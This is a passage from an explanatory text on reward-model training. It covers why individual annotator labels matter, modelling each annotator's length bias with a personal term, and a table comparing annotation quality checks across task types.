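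The share of annotators who chose each answer still doesn't show who chose what. If one annotator in five reports a real error in answer A and chooses B, B's share is 20%, and the reward model still learns to favour A, only less strongly. A requester with individual labels could notice that the same annotator often disagrees with the others about dates, check a few of her cases and correct the labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, suggests giving extra weight to items where a single annotator flags a problem. That makes sense if missing a problem is worse than a false alarm, but it also gives more influence to careless annotators who flag things at random.

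An annotator's labels also reflect personal habits. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who gave a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 items, and notes that such patterns can't be seen once the annotators' identifiers are removed from a dataset. This annotator's labels would then look like evidence that the texts weren't emotional.

A reward model can use identifiers in several ways. It can estimate each annotator's fondness for length separately from the quality of the responses, by adding a personal term to the usual formula:

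P(annotator i prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b_i × d))

Here d is how much longer A is than B, and b_i is how strongly annotator i favours length. The developer can then leave out the personal term when scoring new responses, or keep it for a model that adapts to each user. Leaving it out removes only differences between annotators. If everyone favours length equally, the developer can't tell from the data whether the longer responses are better or merely longer, and needs gold questions or checked facts to find out. A model can also predict the whole spread of opinion, as Fleisig and colleagues' model did for offensive comments, and send disputed cases to people. These methods need enough labels from each annotator, who can be identified by a pseudonym.

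The best combination of checks depends on what the task asks for:

| Check | Known answer | Written standard | Personal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Good, if some polished responses are wrong | Good for clear cases | Only to catch inattention |
| Expert review | Good, if the expert looks things up | Good, and can reveal gaps in the standard | Poor, because the expert's taste isn't a correct answer |
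| Peer truth serum and multi-item rules | Risky if annotators share a shortcut | Risky if annotators share a misreading | Possible in theory, but hard to apply to pairwise comparisons |
| Bayesian truth serum | Unnecessary if the requester can check some answers | Rarely worth the extra question | Possible with many annotators per item |
| Self-consistency | Catches random clicking but not repeated mistakes | Catches random clicking but not a stable misreading | Useful, if the requester allows for changes of mind |
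| Written reasons | Good, because others can check them | Good for seeing which rule people applied | Useful for understanding views but not for marking them |
| Individual labels | Help to trace who makes which mistakes | Help to find unclear rules | Essential, because the differences are the data |
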